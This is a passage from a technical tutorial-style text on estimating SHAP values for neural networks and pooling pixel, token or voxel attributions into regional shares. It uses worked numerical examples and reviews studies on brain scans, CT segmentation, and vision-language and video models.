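Here C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so in practice the values must add up exactly to the total.

With three players, the other six coalitions each have a weight of 1/3. Patch a1 adds 2 when it is alone and 8 when it arrives last, and the best compromise is the midpoint, 5. The midpoints for a2 and b are 3 and 4. The three midpoints sum to 12, which is 3 too many, so the constraint lowers each by 1, giving the familiar values of 4 for a1, 2 for a2 and 3 for b.

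With thousands of players, KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights and fits the regression to the sample. Very small and very large coalitions come up often. With 1,000 players, about 13% of the sampled coalitions contain either a single player or all but one.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, could not prove that the standard version of KernelSHAP is unbiased, but in their experiments the bias was negligible and nearly all the error was random. For a closely related version, they proved that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of sampled coalitions. They also recommended drawing each coalition together with its complement, the set of all other players. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that this pairing is beneficial and that the errors of the paired estimates approach a normal distribution. OddSHAP, the method in *An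 Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, fits only the part of v that changes sign when a coalition is replaced by its complement, because the rest of v has no effect on the Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee reported that KernelSHAP needs fewer runs than sampling for similar accuracy. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found the opposite on three datasets with 12 to 96 inputs. To reach the same accuracy, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs and random orders needed 300 to 1,000. Pairing reduced the ranges to 250 to 1,000 for KernelSHAP and 200 to 500 for random orders. The results probably differ because Lundberg and Lee's comparison method sampled separately for each player, whereas one random order provides an observation for every player.

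Both methods can fail badly when there are many players and few runs per player. Stiller and colleagues measured this for a network that predicts a simple fluid flow (Burgers' equation). They used 300,000 runs per explanation to compute reference values. The table shows the median correlation of each method's values with the reference. It also includes integrated gradients and the group's own trained explainer, OperatorSHAP, for comparison.

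| Players | KernelSHAP runs per player | KernelSHAP | Integrated gradients | OperatorSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.958 | 0.900 |

At 1,024 players, KernelSHAP's values added up to the right total but were essentially noise, with a typical error 28 times the typical size of the true values.

When there are fewer sampled coalitions than players, the regression has infinitely many solutions. Software can pick one by adding a penalty, and the SHAP package offers a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. This makes a tidier map, but it can erase a region whose influence is spread thinly over thousands of pixels. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for one handwritten digit, or about 64 per pixel. At that rate, a 50,176-pixel photograph would need 3.2 million samples.

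### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP, which some papers write as Deep SHAP, avoids coalitions altogether. It works backwards through the network from a difference between two outputs:

1. Run the real input and one background input through the network, and record the activity of every unit for both.
2. Start at the output, where the difference between the two scores is the total to divide.
3. Where a layer computes a weighted sum, credit each of its inputs with its weight times the difference in that input.
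4. Where a unit applies a nonlinear function, such as turning negative numbers into 0, divide the change in the unit's output by the change in its input, and multiply the credits by that ratio. This is the rescale rule.
5. Repeat for every background input and average the results.

The original version used a single background input, the average of the data. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, showed that for a nonlinear network one should explain the input against each background input separately and then average the results. They also proved that the result equals the Shapley values if every layer is linear.

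Deep networks are nonlinear, and a single unit can show the error this causes in the rescale rule. Suppose a unit outputs 2p + q − 2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and that pixels p and q are both 1 in the image and 0 in the background. The sum inside the unit rises from −2 to 1, with p contributing 2 of the increase and q contributing 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the rescale rule multiplies each contribution by 1/3, assigning 2/3 to p and 1/3 to q. But neither pixel can activate the unit alone, so the whole output is a joint effect and the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

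DeepSHAP's values also depend on how the network computes its output. Sundararajan and Najmi use the product of three inputs, all 1 in the example and 0 in the baseline. If a network multiplies x1 by x2 and then multiplies the result by x3, DeepSHAP gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x2 by x3 first, x1 gets the 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. The Shapley values are 1/3 each for both networks, because both compute the same function. A region made up of x1 and x2 would have a share of 50% in the first network and 75% in the second, but the correct share is 67%.

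These errors are systematic, so more background inputs will not remove them. Chen, Lundberg and Lee themselves suggest DeepSHAP for debugging and for findings that someone will investigate further. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest letting a method with stronger guarantees run to completion, or using a simpler model.

### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP, also called expected gradients, draws a background input b and a random number t between 0 and 1. It then blends the background with the real input x, so that t = 0 is pure background and t = 1 is the full image, and computes the network's gradient at the blend. The gradient shows how fast the score changes as each pixel changes slightly. The estimate is an average over many draws, in the form that *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) gives:

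φ(i) ≈ average of (x_i − b_i) × (gradient for pixel i at b + t(x − b))

With a single fixed background input, this method is a random-sampling version of integrated gradients. One gradient covers all the pixels, so the computation per draw hardly depends on how many there are. For text, the method blends embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and the analyst sums the results over each token's numbers. Most blends do not correspond to any word.

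This estimates the Aumann–Shapley value, a 1974 extension of the Shapley value to players that can be partly present. The Shapley calculation switches each pixel on in one step while the others are fully on or fully off, whereas here all the pixels fade in together. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two by dividing each pixel's change into many tiny steps and treating every step as a player. As the steps shrink, the sum of the Shapley values for a pixel's steps approaches that pixel's Aumann–Shapley value.

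They give the cube of x1 + x2 as an example, with x1 = 5, x2 = 1 and a baseline of zero. Shapley values divide the total of 216 into 170 for x1 and 46 for x2, while Aumann–Shapley values divide it into 180 and 36. x1's share is therefore 79% by the first definition and 83% by the second, and more sampling won't close this gap. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) shows that the two agree when the score is a sum of separate functions of the inputs, with no joint effects.

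Stiller and colleagues proved that Shapley values on finer and finer grids approach the Aumann–Shapley value when the value function depends only on how much of each small area is present. An image classifier may not meet this condition, because it may give very different scores to a photograph with half its pixels blacked out at random and to the same photograph at half brightness. The result therefore does not guarantee convergence for photographs.

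Gradient-based methods also fail when a network's output changes in jumps. When Stiller and colleagues explained a yes-or-no version of their networks' predictions, integrated gradients gave every pixel a value of 0.

In the unit with pixels p and q, the gradient is zero until t passes 2/3, and after that it is 2 for p and 1 for q. GradientSHAP therefore gives 2/3 and 1/3, the same as DeepSHAP. The two methods always agree for a single unit with one background input, because both divide the change in the unit's output in proportion to the changes in its weighted inputs. So the near-identical temperature maps from DeepSHAP and integrated gradients in the previous section are weak evidence that either method was close to the Shapley values.

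### Trained explainers

FastSHAP instead does most of the computation in advance by training a second network, the explainer, to output all the values for an input at once. During training, FastSHAP picks an input and a random coalition S, adds up the explainer's values for the members of S, and adjusts the explainer to reduce the squared difference between this sum and v(S). This applies KernelSHAP's regression across a whole dataset, so training doesn't need correct SHAP values as targets.

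FastSHAP's raw outputs need not add up to the total. The method can correct this by dividing the gap equally among the pixels or tokens, and Jethani and colleagues prove that this brings the values as a whole closer to the true ones. But when the values are pooled, a region with 30% of the pixels receives 30% of the correction whether or not the network uses that region. Jethani and colleagues left the correction out of their image experiments, so an analyst who wants shares from a similar explainer has to check that the values add up to the total.

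On the tabular datasets, FastSHAP was about as accurate in a single pass as the best sampling method was after 200 to 500 runs, which is good for one pass but not especially precise. On images, the players were 196 square patches. The researchers had no correct values to compare with, so they tested whether removing or keeping the highest-ranked patches changed the predicted label. FastSHAP did well, but this tests the ranking, not the sums that a regional share needs.

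Seq2SHAP, from Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, extends the idea to models that take an image and a question of any length. For each training example, it runs the model on 512 coalitions and solves the KernelSHAP regression to estimate the SHAP values. It then trains a small explainer to reproduce these estimates from the model's internal representation of each token. Explaining a new example takes two runs of the model and one of the explainer. This took 0.13 seconds, compared with 23.37 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions, a reported speed-up of 187 times.

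Seq2SHAP's speed-up is smaller at similar accuracy. Across two sets of questions, its results had correlations of 0.989 and 0.991 with those of KernelSHAP using 1,500 coalitions. KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions did slightly better, at 0.994 and 0.996, and Seq2SHAP was 26 times as fast as that version. These correlations are for a score that combines the average text value and the average image value, so they are weak evidence about individual tokens. They are also not evidence about prompts with thousands of players, because the researchers shrank the images and grouped their patches, which left about 25 players per question in one test.

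Training an explainer also takes many runs of the model, so it saves computation only after enough explanations. Seq2SHAP's training data included 9,000 questions from one dataset, which required 4.6 million runs at 512 coalitions per question. By that count, Seq2SHAP starts to save runs after about 3,100 explanations if each would otherwise need 1,500 coalitions, or after about 23,000 if each would need only 200. Stiller and colleagues estimate that OperatorSHAP breaks even after between 11,000 and 370,000 explanations. A trained explainer therefore makes sense for a company that explains every prediction of a fixed model, but not for a researcher with 50 scans.

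The table compares the estimators. Jethani and colleagues reported the times for 1,000 images from Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. They used 196 players for KernelSHAP and FastSHAP. The time in GradientSHAP's row is for integrated gradients.

| Estimator | What it estimates | Do the values add up to the total? | Minutes per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | Shapley values | Always | not measured |
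| KernelSHAP | Shapley values | Always, by constraint | 1,090 |
| DeepSHAP | Shapley values of small parts, chained together | Always, if the software supports every layer | 6 |
| GradientSHAP | Aumann–Shapley values | Only approximately | 0.9 |
| FastSHAP | Shapley values, as learned from a dataset | Only after a correction | 0.04, plus 146 for training |

For a handful of images with a few hundred players each, the safest choice is to sample random player orders and pair each with its reverse, because this estimates the right quantity and the error is easy to measure. At pixel level, the fast methods may be the only practical ones, and a paper that uses them should name the quantity they estimate.

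### How noise turns into a regional share

Small errors in pixel values can add up to a large regional share. Suppose an image has 10,000 background pixels with a true value of 0 and 100 object pixels with a true value of 0.01 each, so the true totals are 0 for the background and 1 for the object. Suppose also that each pixel's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ = 0.001, a tenth of an object pixel's true value.

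If the analyst keeps the signs, positive and negative errors mostly cancel. The variances add, so the empty region's sum has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. Its estimated share is 0%, give or take about 10 percentage points.

If the analyst adds up absolute values, nothing cancels. The average size of a normal error e is

average of |e| = 2 × ∫₀^∞ e × [1 / (σ√(2π))] × exp(−e² / 2σ²) de = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

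The factor of 2 comes from counting negative errors the same as positive ones, and the integral of e × exp(−e² / 2σ²) from 0 to infinity is σ². The empty region's absolute sum is therefore about 10,000 × 0.0008 = 8, while the object's stays at about 1. The empty region gets 8/9, or about 89%, of the total absolute sum, even though it contributes nothing.

Repeating the calculation would not expose the problem, because the absolute sum over so many pixels would change little and the share would again be 89%, to within a fraction of a percentage point. More samples help, but slowly. With 100 times as many, the errors are a tenth as large and the empty region still gets 44%. Reducing its share to below 5% takes about 23,000 times as many. As the noise grows much larger than the real values, each region's absolute share approaches its share of the image's area.

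Real errors are rarely independent. Correlation does not change the expected absolute sum, since that depends only on the size of each pixel's error. For the signed sum it matters a great deal. If every pair of errors among m pixels has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is

m × σ² × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With m = 10,000, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the empty region's sum from 0.1 to 1, as large as the object's whole contribution. Negative correlations reduce the standard deviation, as they did for a1 and a2.

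Forcing the values to satisfy completeness creates negative correlations between their errors. Suppose the errors start out independent and the software then divides the gap equally among all 10,100 pixels. The error in the empty region's sum is then equal and opposite to the error in the object's. Each has a standard deviation of σ × √(10,000 × 100 / 10,100), or about 0.01, so the empty region's signed share is 0% give or take 1 point. But the correction barely changes individual pixels, so its absolute share remains 89%. The correction also can't remove an error shared by one region's pixels but not the other's.

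### Checking the estimates

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of all the values and the total they should add up to, divided by the size of that total. It is informative for GradientSHAP because a finite number of draws only approximates the integration. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced the method and shows that expected gradients satisfy completeness, but *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) adds the condition that the integration must be exact. In the unit with pixels p and q, 100 draws would give a total of 1 ± 0.14, but the shares would still be exactly 2/3 and 1/3, so the gap does not measure the error in a share. With DeepSHAP, a gap suggests that the software has no proper rule for one of the network's layers. KernelSHAP and random orders guarantee a zero gap,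 so a zero gap is not evidence that their values are accurate.

Even when SHAP values are guaranteed to add up to a total, they can fail to match that total if the analyst measures it again. When Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues recomputed the full-input scores behind their KernelSHAP values, the gap averaged 11% of the total and reached 51% for one question. They attribute such gaps to measurement noise. An analyst can estimate this noise by scoring the complete input and the fully blanked input twice under the same settings.

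Repeating the estimate with new random seeds measures the sampling error. Calculating the region's share in each run and measuring the spread of the shares works better than computing separate intervals for the region's value and the total, which would miss the correlation between their errors. If ten runs give an average share of 62% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of the average is 4/√10 ≈ 1.3 points, and the 95% interval, using the t-distribution for ten runs, is 59% to 65%. If the signed total is close to zero in some runs, the shares will vary widely, and it is better to report the region's value in units of the score.

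The interval covers only random error. For absolute shares, the analyst should also repeat the calculation with four times as many samples, because a share that keeps falling as the samples increase is partly noise. When an area of an image is identical to its baseline, such as a black border with a black baseline, the true values there are 0, so the absolute sum that KernelSHAP or random orders give this area directly measures the noise.

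Covert and Lee's result also shows how many more coalitions a more precise estimate needs. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so reducing a standard error from 5 points to 1 takes 25 times as many.

To test for systematic errors, the analyst can divide the image or prompt into about 12 large pieces and calculate their Shapley values exactly, which takes 4,096 runs for 12 pieces. KernelSHAP and random orders should reproduce these values when they use the same pieces as players. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP are harder to check this way because they produce pixel values, and the sum of a piece's pixel values can differ from the piece's own Shapley value even when every estimate is perfect. A test with few players also can't show whether the analyst has enough samples for many players. In Stiller and colleagues' experiment, KernelSHAP was almost perfect with 64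 players but useless with 1,024.

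## Pooling pixel or token values into a region's share

After estimating a SHAP value for every pixel or token, the analyst has to combine the values in each region into one number. The simplest way is to add them. Researchers also add their absolute values, add only the positive values, or take averages. Depending on the method, the same region can account for a third of a prediction or most of it.

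Suppose region A has two pixels with SHAP values of +5 and −4, and region B has four pixels with values of +0.5 each. The six values add up to 3, which is the total to divide between the two regions.

| Formula | Region A | Region B | A's share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 1 | 2 | 33% | How much of the total does the region account for on balance? |
| Absolute sum | 9 | 2 | 82% | How much of all the influence, for and against, lies in the region? |
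| Positive part | 5 | 2 | 71% | How much of the evidence for the score lies in the region? |
| Signed mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | How does the region's average pixel push the score? |
| Absolute mean | 4.5 | 0.5 | 90% | How strongly does the region's average pixel push, in either direction? |

In every row,

share of region R = q(R) / (sum of q over all regions)

and the rows differ only in q. For the signed sum, q(R) is the sum of φ(i) over the region's pixels. For the absolute sum it is the sum of |φ(i)|, and for the positive part it is the sum of max(φ(i), 0). The two means divide the signed and absolute sums by the number of pixels in R.

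### Size and opposing evidence

Only the signed sum keeps completeness, because the regions' values of 1 and 2 add up to the total of 3. The absolute shares add up to 100% of 11, which is not the difference between any two of the network's scores. A therefore holds 82% of the absolute attribution but does not account for 82% of the prediction.

In the signed sum, evidence for and against the score cancels within a region, so A gets half as much as B although it contains the two most influential pixels in the image. The absolute sum includes the full influence of both pixels but discards their signs, so A would also get 9 if both counted in favour of the score. The positive part leaves out the −4, so the resulting 71% doesn't show that A also contains all the evidence against the score.

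Absolute sums favour large regions because an extra pixel can raise the sum but never lower it, even when its value is only estimation noise. A large region can also have a large signed sum, but only if its pixel values mostly have the same sign.

Averages remove this advantage, but they make the share depend on how the analyst draws the regions. If A's outline also included two pixels worth 0, its signed mean would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and its share from 50% to 33%. Splitting B in half would also lower A's signed-mean share to 33%, because three regions would then each have a mean of 0.5. Neither change would affect any share based on sums.

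The signed-mean share also depends on the size of the units. If the analyst cut each of B's pixels into four, each worth 0.125, B's sum would still be 2, but A's signed-mean share would rise from 50% to 80%. This is a serious problem when comparing text with images, because words and image patches have no common unit of size, and the analyst has to decide how many patches count as much as one word.

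The safest option is to publish each region's sum of positive values, sum of negative values and pixel count. In the example, these are 5, −4 and 2 for A, and 2, 0 and 4 for B. Readers can then work out all five shares and see how much evidence cancelled.

### When the total is close to zero

A signed share divides by the total, so it becomes useless when the total is small. Suppose an input has only two regions, worth +5 and −4.9. The total is 0.1, and the shares are 5,000% and −4,900%. If a second estimate puts the second region at −5.1, a change of about 4%, the total becomes −0.1 and both shares reverse sign, to −5,000% and 5,100%.

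The signed sum fails in the opposite way when a region's two pixels have values of +5 and −4.9. The region's total is 0.1, so its share is about 5% if the only other region has a total of 2. This makes the region look almost irrelevant, although changing either pixel alone might change the score a lot.

Small totals are common when a network's prediction is uncertain, because its score is then close to that of a neutral reference. A quick check is to divide the absolute value of the total by the sum of the absolute values. This ratio is 27% in the six-pixel example and 1% for +5 and −4.9. When it is as low as 1%, the analyst should report the values themselves instead of percentages.

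### Taking absolute values before or after combining

"Absolute share" is ambiguous because the analyst can drop the signs before or after adding up each region's values. In the six-pixel example, region A's share is 9/11, or 82%, if the signs are dropped before adding, and |1| / (|1| + |2|), or 33%, if they are dropped afterwards. The brightness example in the section on replacements dropped them afterwards, but the order made no difference there because each region had a single value.

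The same choice comes up whenever one pixel has several values to combine. Values with opposite signs cancel if the analyst combines them first, and they all count if the analyst takes absolute values first.

**Colour channels.** Some methods give separate values to the red, green and blue channels of a pixel. If these are +3, −2 and −1, the pixel's value is 0 if the analyst adds them with their signs and 6 if the analyst drops the signs first. In one comparison of baselines, Chen, Lundberg and Lee drew their attribution maps by adding the absolute values of the three channels. This is a reasonable way to show which pixels had any effect, but the map's values no longer add up to the score. For a regional share, adding the signed values is usually better, because the share describes the region as a whole rather than its separate colours.

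A pixel's effect on the choice between two classes is the difference between its SHAP values for their logits. If a pixel adds 2 to the logit for "pneumonia" and 2 to the logit for "healthy", the difference is 0, so the pixel doesn't help the network choose between them. Averaging the absolute values over the two classes instead gives 2, which measures how much the pixel changes the logits, whether or not it favors either class.

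A network that predicts survival may produce one score for the next two years and another for later years. A brain area can raise one score and lower the other. Averaging the area's signed SHAP values across periods would hide these opposing effects, and averaging absolute values would hide which period the area affected. If there are only a few periods, reporting them separately is better.

When several runs estimate the same SHAP value for one network using different random seeds, the analyst should average the signed estimates, because their errors partly cancel. Values from separately trained networks are harder to combine. If five networks give a pixel values of +1, −1, +1, −1 and 0, the signed average is 0 and the average absolute value is 0.8. The 0.8 could mean that each network relies on the pixel differently, or that training left the pixel's effect to chance.

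Absolute values usually have to be taken before averaging a pixel's SHAP values over people, because signed values can cancel. Suppose two patients' scores depend on a single pixel and are 3 and 5, and the same two patients serve as the background data. The average score is 4, so the pixel's values are −1 and +1, which average to 0. With marginal replacement, every pixel's signed average is exactly 0 when the same people serve as cases and background, however much the network relies on that pixel. This is because a pixel's exact SHAP value for patient x compared with patient y is the negative of its value for y compared with x.

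Shares for several people can also be pooled in two ways, by averaging each person's share or by adding up everyone's values before dividing. If region A has 9 out of 10 units of absolute attribution in one person's scan and 10 out of 100 in another's, its average share is 50%, but its share of the combined attribution is 19/110, or 17%. Averaging the shares weights each person equally, while combining the values gives more weight to people with larger total attributions.

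### Regions that overlap or leave pixels out

The formulas so far assume that every pixel belongs to exactly one region. This assumption fails if the analyst outlines both a lung and a tumour inside it, or if some pixels in a scan lie outside every outline.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee proposed a group rescaling rule for such cases. It first puts everything that belongs to no region into a residual group and adds up the signed values in each group. It then multiplies every group's sum by the same factor so that the groups add up to the original total:

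rescaled value of a group = its sum × (sum of all the individual values) / (sum of all the group sums)

The paper's printed formula appears to have this fraction upside down, which would enlarge the excess instead of removing it. The form above restores completeness, which is the stated aim.

For example, suppose the SHAP values sum to 2 in healthy lung tissue, 3 in a tumour inside the lung and 1 in the rest of the image, for a total of 6. The lung outline includes the tumour, so the group sums are 5 for the lung, 3 for the tumour and 1 for the rest. These add up to 9, so the rescaling factor is 6/9. The rescaled values are 3.33, 2 and 0.67, or shares of 56%, 33% and 11%.

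The rule cuts the share of the rest of the image from 17% to 11%, even though the rest of the image overlaps with no other group. With signed values, the rule can make a worse error and reverse the groups' signs. Suppose the lung tissue outside the tumour is worth +4, the tumour is worth −3, and everything else is worth 0, for a total of 1. The lung group includes the tumour, so it sums to 1, while the tumour group sums to −3. Together the groups sum to −2, so the rule multiplies each by −1/2 to match the total. The lung's value becomes −0.5 and the tumour's becomes +1.5, which add up to 1 as intended.

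Dividing the image into non-overlapping pieces is safer. In the first example, healthy lung gets 33%, the tumour 50% and the rest 17%. The analyst can also report 83% for the whole lung, as long as nobody adds that to the tumour's 50%.

Rescaling makes more sense when hundreds of groups overlap in complicated ways. Chen, Lundberg and Lee designed the rule for gene expression data, in which one gene can belong to several biological pathways. They applied it to two networks, one predicting Alzheimer's disease and the other predicting the stage of breast cancer tumours. Earlier medical research had linked several of the highest-ranked pathways to these diseases, which makes the rankings plausible, but a network could also have used other genes that vary along with those pathways.

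Even when regions don't overlap, the measurements assigned to each can change between recordings. In *Explainable fNIRS-based pain decoding under pharmacological conditions via deep transfer learning approach*, Eken, Yüce and colleagues (2024) used DeepSHAP to compare brain regions in networks that recognise responses to painful stimuli. Each response consisted of 31 time points on 24 channels, which measured blood oxygen through the scalp. The channels covered ten regions in the morphine sessions but only nine in the placebo sessions, possibly because the cap sat slightly differently. An analyst comparing shares between such sessions should check that each region contains the same channels in both, since otherwise a region can gain or lose credit merely because its boundary moved.

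### Brain areas and organs

Romano, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning for risk-based stratification of cognitively impaired individuals*, pooled the SHAP values of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, by absolute mean. Their network uses a brain scan of someone with mild cognitive impairment to predict the risk of progression to Alzheimer's disease in three periods, which end 24, 48 and 108 months after the visit. They used DeepSHAP with only six background scans because of the memory it required, and explained predictions for 508 people from a separate group of patients.

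For each person and voxel, the team averaged the absolute values over the three periods and five model runs, then averaged the results over the voxels in each of ten brain regions. The mesial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, had the highest average in all four of the study's risk groups. The parietal lobe and the rest of the temporal lobe came next, followed by the frontal lobe. This is consistent with medical knowledge that the disease typically damages the hippocampus early.

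Averaging kept the large lobes from ranking first just because they contain more voxels. But the result does not show that the mesial temporal lobe accounted for the largest part of the predictions. A lobe with 20 times as many voxels and a quarter of the average absolute value would have five times the absolute sum.

The direction of the effects is also missing. Romano and colleagues conclude that they identified regions important for predicting increased risk, but a voxel that lowers the predicted risk can have the same absolute value as one that raises it. Because they dropped the signs before averaging over the model runs, a voxel whose sign varied between runs could also score as high as one whose sign stayed the same. The ranking is good evidence that voxels in the mesial temporal lobe had unusually large values, but signed sums were also needed to show whether those voxels raised or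 lowered the predicted risk.

*Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) uses the absolute sum. Its method, Agg2Exp, explains networks that assign a label such as "heart" or "ribs" to every voxel of a CT scan. Each voxel has a separate value for each label, so a scan of 512 × 512 × 512 voxels with 17 labels has more than two billion values.

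To get a single score for a label, the method adds up the network's logits for that label over all the voxels that received it. The influence of region b on label a is then

share of b for label a = (sum of |value for a| over the voxels in b) / (sum of |value for a| over all voxels)

and the method averages these shares over scans. The result is a table with 17 rows and 17 columns that shows how much each organ contributes to the recognition of every other organ.

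The team's main application pools SmoothGrad values rather than SHAP values. SmoothGrad averages the network's gradients over noisy copies of the input. Its values do not add up to a score difference, so they lack completeness even before pooling. The pooled shares describe where the network is sensitive to small changes and do not divide the prediction among regions.

The shares were still informative. The network recognised ribs mostly from the ribs themselves, but it relied heavily on the heart and lungs to recognise the pulmonary vein. It used the least surrounding context for the trachea and thyroid gland, and almost nothing but context for the lungs.

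Chrabaszcz and colleagues also searched for scans with unusual shares among 127 chest scans from a private collection. For the lower right lung, the most unusual scans came from patients with severe changes in or near that lung. On a public test set, scans with more unusual shares tended to have different segmentation accuracy (p ≈ 0.0024). Absolute shares work well here because finding scans on which the network behaves differently only requires shares that are comparable from scan to scan.

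The team also calculated shares for diseased areas such as fluid around the lungs. Every voxel belongs to one of the 17 labels, including "background", so these shares cover voxels already counted in the shares of the labelled regions.

### Text against images

For models that take both text and images, the usual question is whether the model looks at the picture or guesses from the words. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, answer it with absolute sums:

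text share = (sum of |φ(i)| over text tokens) / (sum of |φ(i)| over text tokens and image patches)

The image share is the remainder. The measure ignores the signs of the SHAP values because its purpose is to show whether the model uses a token at all, whichever way the token pushes the prediction. Unlike tests that remove the image and count mistakes, it does not depend on whether the answer is right, so it can also detect when a model used the image but misread it.

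To keep the longer input from dominating the sum, they cut the image into about as many patches as there were text tokens, 16 for most examples. This balances the number of patches and tokens without averaging. But the same picture gets smaller patches when its caption is longer, so shares for captions of different lengths are not strictly comparable.

They tested six models, mostly on judging whether a caption matches an image. Averaged over a set of captions for real photographs, the text share was 51% for CLIP, 42% for LXMERT and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. Earlier studies disagreed about whether such models generally favour text or images, and these results suggest the answer depends on the model. LXMERT's text share also rose from 36% for matching captions to 63% for captions taken at random from other images.

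The shares seem to measure something other than accuracy. In one counting test, switching to captions with less common numbers lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 69% to 43%, but its text share only fell from 47% to 46%. A stable share near 50% is still ambiguous, because sampling errors also pull the share towards 50% when the numbers of tokens and patches are similar. Parcalabescu and Frank sampled only about two coalitions per player. They argue that the errors average out over a dataset, but errors in absolute values don't cancel.

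The text share ignores the signs of SHAP values, so it counts a word in the same way whether the word raises or lowers a model's matching score. In one of the paper's own examples, the caption for a photograph of a phone wrongly mentions a keyboard. The word "keyboard" lowered ALBEF's score, as it should, but raised the scores of CLIP and LXMERT.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the measure to models that write their answers one token at a time. Every input then has a separate value for each output token. The new version works as follows:

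1. For each output token, divide every input's value by the sum of all the inputs' absolute values.
2. Average these ratios over the output tokens, keeping their signs.
3. Take the absolute values of the averages and add them up separately for text and image.

Dividing first prevents one output token with large values from dominating the rest, though it also gives "the" as much weight as "yellow". The signed average in the second step can cancel an input's contributions when their signs differ across output tokens. Suppose the input is one word and one patch, and the output has two tokens. The word's ratio is +0.5 for both tokens, and the patch's is +0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other. The patch averages to 0, so the text share is 100%. Taking absolute values before averaging would make it 50%.

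In a test with questions about images, four models with 7 billion parameters each had text shares of 85% to 97%. These shares fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models explained their answers, and Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that images matter more for explanations than for answers. They rule out the greater length of explanations as the cause because they matched the numbers of text tokens and image patches in the input. However, a longer output still gives each input's values more chances to cancel, and text and image values may not cancel equally. Taking absolute values before they can cancel would show how much of the difference remains.

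### Frames against words

In video, regions can differ so much in their number of players that the choice between sums and averages can reverse a comparison. Pollard and Wray (2025) studied six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*. They treated each whole frame and each word as a player and used the logit of the correct answer as the score. They estimated the players' values from 5,000 coalitions per question, then calculated shares for the video, question and answer options by both absolute sum and absolute mean.

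The table shows the video's share for two of the models on 50 questions from EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos.

| Model | Frames | Video's share by absolute sum | Video's share by absolute mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3 | up to 180 | 30% | 14% |
| InternVideo | 10 | 20% | 51% |

VideoLLaMA3 uses the video more than InternVideo does by absolute sum, but less by absolute mean. The number of frames explains most of the reversal. If 180 frames account for 30% of the absolute attribution, they average about 0.17% each, whereas ten frames that account for 20% average 2% each. Neighbouring frames in a long video also look much alike, so losing any one of them may matter little. A small average per frame therefore does not mean that the model ignores the video.

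Blanking the whole video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 26 percentage points and InternVideo's by 14, which fits the absolute sums better than the means. But VideoLLaMA3 started with higher accuracy, 70% against 36%, so the comparison is only a rough guide. The absolute mean only measures whether a typical frame matters as much as a typical word. Pollard and Wray use it to argue that models undervalue frames, and it does show that each frame gets little credit on average, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on the video as a whole.

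Averages can also shift when researchers change the text. When Pollard and Wray added more wrong answers to each question, the video's share by absolute mean rose. They conclude that harder questions make models depend more on the video. Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because extra answers that the model can easily dismiss lower the average value of an answer word. With ten extra answers, blanking the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's score on EgoSchema by 40 points, up from 26. This supports their interpretation, but on a set of questions about hour-long videos, the drop shrank from 20 points to 15.

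### A score that keeps the signs

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues object that unsigned shares cannot show whether an input pulls a model towards its "language prior", the answer it would give from the text alone. If a model answers "yellow" to a question about a green banana, the image's absolute share might be large whether the image pulled the answer towards "yellow" or away from it.

Their bias score from the section on replacements, called LPB for language prior bias, builds the direction into the value function. Let D(S) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's text-only answer probabilities and those it gives when coalition S is present. Then

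v(S) = D(nothing present) − D(S)

so a positive SHAP value means that a token or patch moves the answer towards the language prior. They average the signed values over the text tokens to get T and over the groups of image patches to get V, and combine the two averages:

LPB = T − [ln(1 + e^(−V)) − ln 2]

With T = 0.2 and V = −0.5, the image opposes the prior and LPB is −0.08. If V is +0.5 instead, the image supports the prior and LPB is 0.42. LPB is a score with no fixed range, not a share.

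The bracket is meant to credit an image only when it overrides the prior. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues describe it as close to zero when the image supports the prior, but as V grows the formula approaches −ln 2, or about −0.69. An image that agrees with the prior can therefore raise the score by up to 0.69. For values near zero, the formula is roughly T + V/2, which counts the image half as much as the text.

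They tested the score on pictures that contradict common sense, each paired with a statement for the model to judge true or false. Across nine models and 7,578 answers, LPB had a rank correlation of −0.568 with correctness. Accuracy was 96% in the lowest-scoring tenth of answers and 15% in the highest-scoring tenth. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one had the higher score about 84% of the time.

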